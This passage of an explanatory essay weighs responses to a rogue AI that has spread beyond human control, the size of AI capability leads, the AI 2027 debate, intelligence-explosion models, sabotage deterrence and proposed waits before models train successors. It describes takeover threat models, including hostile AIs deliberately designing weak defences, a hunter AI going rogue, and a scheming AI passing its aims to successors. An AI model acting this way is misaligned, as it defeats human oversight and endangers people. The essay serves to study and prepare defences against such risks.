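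| Releasing AI programs that compete with it for computing power | Could deprive it of computers, but it might adapt and destroy them | The programs would use up computers that people need, and might be hard to stop |
| Releasing AI that hunts it down and deletes it | Could remove it, if the hunter were capable enough | The hunter might escape human control |

Vermeer finds the nuclear option the hardest to justify. If one explosion strongly affects 100,000 square kilometers, it would take about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. No one could know beforehand how well this would work. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might strike back. People would also lose electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, which might still have robots or backup copies.

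An internet shutdown would be less destructive but would probably be incomplete. The network has no central switch, and much of it belongs to companies outside the United States. A capable AI might find other routes, and people would have to hunt for its remaining copies without the internet. A shutdown makes more sense as a way to gain time for another response than as the only response.

Vermeer thinks defensive AI is more likely to work than the other options, although nobody has built the tools he describes. His main doubt is about loyalty. An AI built to hunt a rogue one may lose if it has to ask permission at every step and its target doesn't, but it could go rogue itself if it has as much independence as its target. He thinks the hunter's greater computing power might make up for the restrictions, but nobody has tested this.

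Vermeer deliberately studies an extreme case. He assumes an AI that has spread, or soon will, and that can keep running without people to maintain its machines, which no AI could do for long today. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center or isolating part of a network, as well as attempts to deter or bargain with the AI. His conclusion that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably therefore applies to an AI that people have failed to stop early, not to one found on a few thousand servers.

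Some of the difficulty comes from the requirement that one country act alone and at once. If governments and companies had agreed in advance who would shut down which computers and how to stay in touch while doing it, they could respond in many places at the same time and do far less damage. Vermeer recommends making such plans before a crisis, and putting even more effort into preventing one.

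## How far ahead would one AI have to be to defeat the rest?

A defending AI can make up for being weaker than the AI it opposes if it has enough extra computing power, depending on how far ahead the attacker is. We can't judge a lead measured in months without knowing how fast AI is improving, because a rival a few months behind may be nearly equal when progress is slow but far too weak to compete when it is fast.

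### What three months is worth

Suppose that an AI's capability is the amount of useful work it gets out of each chip, and that this amount doubles at a steady pace. The leading AI's advantage over a rival on the same path is then

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

A rogue AI with 10,000 chips would have to be about 6.6 doublings ahead to match defenders with a million chips (2^6.6 ≈ 100).

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead that offsets 100 times as many chips |
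|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times | 6.6 years |
| Three months | 2 times | 20 months |
| Month | 8 times | 6.6 months |
| Week | About 8,000 times | 6.6 weeks |

Real capability includes several kinds of skill and knowledge, and more chips can't substitute for all of them. Leela became much better at odds chess by learning how people play, which Stockfish had not learned through any amount of extra calculation. The table helps show how strongly the value of a lead depends on speed, but it isn't useful for predicting who would win.

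### How large are the leads now?

The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it for download on November 4.

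The size of the lag depends on the test. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. The lag is longer in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds the best open model comparable to closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten in most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again. The gap looks much smaller on a general index reported in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Kimi scored 55 on it in October, ahead of several leading closed models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

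The leading companies are also close to each other in capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind.

All these comparisons use public models, but laboratories also have stronger models they have not released. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, an open model that seems three months behind is really six months behind. The private lead matters more than the public one if a hostile AI emerges inside a leading laboratory, because the AI could act before anyone outside had used it.

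If the hostile AI is a downloaded model, its lag behind the leading models protects people, because defenders can use better ones. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But if the hostile AI is the leading laboratory's own model, the gap puts people at a disadvantage, because every other AI they could use is weaker. A narrow gap would therefore help people against a rogue AI from a top laboratory, but it would also give criminals and rogue copies of open models powerful tools sooner.

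Being behind also doesn't make an AI harmless. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

Today's gaps look manageable partly because of the current speed of progress. In 2026, Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became ten times as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would be about ten times as large.

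### The dispute over AI 2027

In his July 2025 response to the AI 2027 scenario, Vitalik Buterin objected that the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's defenses do not improve. Yet in the same scenario, people cure cancer and even aging by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

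He argued this separately for each of the AI's weapons. Against disease, he estimated that better air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold. A person with measles infects up to about 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would barely spread. Against hacking, developers could use an AI that is excellent at finding flaws to check software before they release it. Against persuasion, each person could have a loyal AI, even one slightly less capable than the persuader, that checks what other AIs tell them.

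Buterin thought this would hold only if the leading AI did not control every local police force and defense system, could not disable all of them at once by hacking, and did not have so much influence over public opinion that nobody wanted to prepare. He did not expect a clean human victory, but he thought a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position in the world.

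In comments on a copy of the essay, the scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo (2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*), says he imagined the leading companies absorbing, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028. The new technologies would exist, but nearly all of them would come from AIs working together toward hostile aims. There would be no independent second-strongest AI to install the filters. He grants that a loyal rival that prepared carefully could defeat any particular attack, including one with biological weapons.

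Kokotajlo also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome, because the stronger AI could find a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was improving itself. At least one of them would also need a loyal AI, and he expects the extra work of making it loyal to set a company back by more than three months.

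Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, disagreed about the six months. He pointed out that both taking over and building defenses would involve years of physical construction. If an attacker needs two years to build its robots and factories, defenders who start six months later still have eighteen months to respond. His argument is strong if the AI plans to win with an army, but weak if it can win by hacking or with a pathogen that spreads before anyone has installed the filters.

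Another participant worried that the hostile AIs would be designing people's defenses and could do it badly on purpose. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts make their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant, since companies often neglect worthwhile reforms and few people conclude that the companies are evil.

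Buterin and Kokotajlo partly agree. Buterin wrote that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead", and Kokotajlo accepted that building a single dominant AI and hoping it is loyal should not be the only plan. They differ mainly over whether rivals would survive long enough to matter. AI 2027 depends on rivals disappearing, but Kokotajlo concedes that the version of the story that ends in catastrophe doesn't really describe how they disappear. Several strong companies still compete in late 2026. That counts against early consolidation, but the mergers he imagines come after AI has taken over AI research, which has not happened yet.

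### Could AI-driven research widen a lead?

If AIs did all the research needed to improve AI software, each improvement would make them better researchers, and progress could speed up without any new chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60 percent chance that this would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. At ten times the recent speed, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the recent rate, roughly the gap between the best models of mid-2024 and those of December 2026.

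Davidson and Houlden illustrate an even larger jump, from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, to 30 million superintelligent ones that think 120 times as fast as people. A laboratory that made this jump even a few months before its rivals would have a research staff they could not match.

Whether progress accelerates depends largely on a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A simplified version shows why. Assume that AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research workforce. Each doubling then takes

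2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If r is 2, the next three take about 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months, and a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable each time. If r is 1, every doubling takes four months. If r is 0.5, the next three take 8, 16 and 32 months, and followers have plenty of time to catch up.

The acceleration might not last. Researchers use up the easiest improvements first, software can't become more efficient forever, and a thousand researchers working in parallel don't make a thousand times as much progress as one. Davidson and Houlden include these limits in their model, but they call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say its specific numbers deserve little trust.

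Experiments may limit research speed the most, because they need computing power as well as ideas. If experiments take up a fifth of research time and AI can't shorten them, even instantaneous thinking would make research only five times as fast. Better researchers might reduce the problem by choosing experiments more carefully or running them on smaller models. If computing power is the main limit, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, which may not be the company with the best model.

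The kind of acceleration also affects who benefits. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three cases. AI might improve only its own software, it might also design better chips, or it might do both and expand the whole industry that makes chips. They expect a software-only explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also included chip production would probably spread power more widely, since it would draw on many countries and industries.

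A lead in AI might also become an economic lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps speeding up, the one that started first pulls further ahead. If a second country follows the leader's growth path six months behind, the leader's economy is 1.4 times as large when output doubles every year, and would be 64 times as large if output came to double every month. Forethought concludes that the leader could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so. The calculation leaves out military intervention, which other countries would have strong reasons to consider while they still could.

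Followers usually catch up partly by hiring the leader's staff, copying its published work and spying on it. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects this to become much harder once AIs do the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets or be able to steal them. The same change would weaken oversight, because if nobody at the leading company understood its newest methods, they would find it harder to notice an AI pursuing its own aims.

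### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rival governments may act before a leader gets far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect others to disable its project. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses range from spying and secret interference with training to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centers. If every government believes the threat, none will try to race ahead.

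The threat of sabotage works only if governments can detect a dangerous lead in time. Satellite photos of a data center can't show whether the AIs inside have found a better way to train their successors. Suppose spies need two months to discover that a rival has automated its research, and officials need another month to decide what to do. If capability doubles every year, the rival will be only 1.2 times as capable by then. If capability doubles every month, the rival will be eight times as capable, and may have used some of that capability to protect its computers. So sabotage is least reliable when progress is fastest, which is also when a lead is most dangerous.

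A government that acts sooner, on weaker evidence, risks attacking a harmless project. Bombing a data center in another country is an act of war, and the country most likely to own the leading AI has nuclear weapons. Its leaders may doubt that anyone would dare to attack and so not be deterred. If they are wrong, the result could be a war. Secret sabotage is less likely to start one, but it may delay a well-run project by only a few weeks, and copies of the AI may survive elsewhere.

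Sabotage aimed at states would protect people from a hostile AI only indirectly, by keeping any one project from getting too far ahead. It could also make matters worse, because destroying the leader's computers might leave a less careful developer in front or remove the defensive AI that people would need later.

### Making the strongest model wait

Amodei has proposed that developers slow themselves down under legal supervision. He called for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and outlined possible legislation in November. One principle in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is a speed limit to stop AIs from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Under this limit, a company that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future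 models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

The wait would give outside evaluators time to examine a model before it influenced the next one. This matters because, as Ord warns, a scheming AI could pass its aims to its successor. If every company obeyed the rule, the leader might stay just as many months ahead, but each month would give it less of an advantage. For example, if the doubling time rose from one month to two, a three-month lead would shrink from an 8-fold advantage to a 2.8-fold one.

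Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. They come from his group's model, which assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The delay is modest because the company continues its research during the wait using its previous AI model, which may be nearly as good.

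Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days only if all research stopped during each one. Lifland is somewhat more favorable, because he values the wait as practice for longer ones. He estimates that it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

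Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time people need to make AI safe. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a complete pause because he thinks it would be infeasible and authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He also prefers to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research, which would slow progress whichever model they used.

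A wait that bound only American companies would use up much of their lead. Lifland's estimate of three and a half to five months is longer than the 93-day gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public American models in December, although unreleased models probably make the real gap larger. A treaty could bind both the United States and China, but each government would need a way to check which models the other country's companies were using for research.
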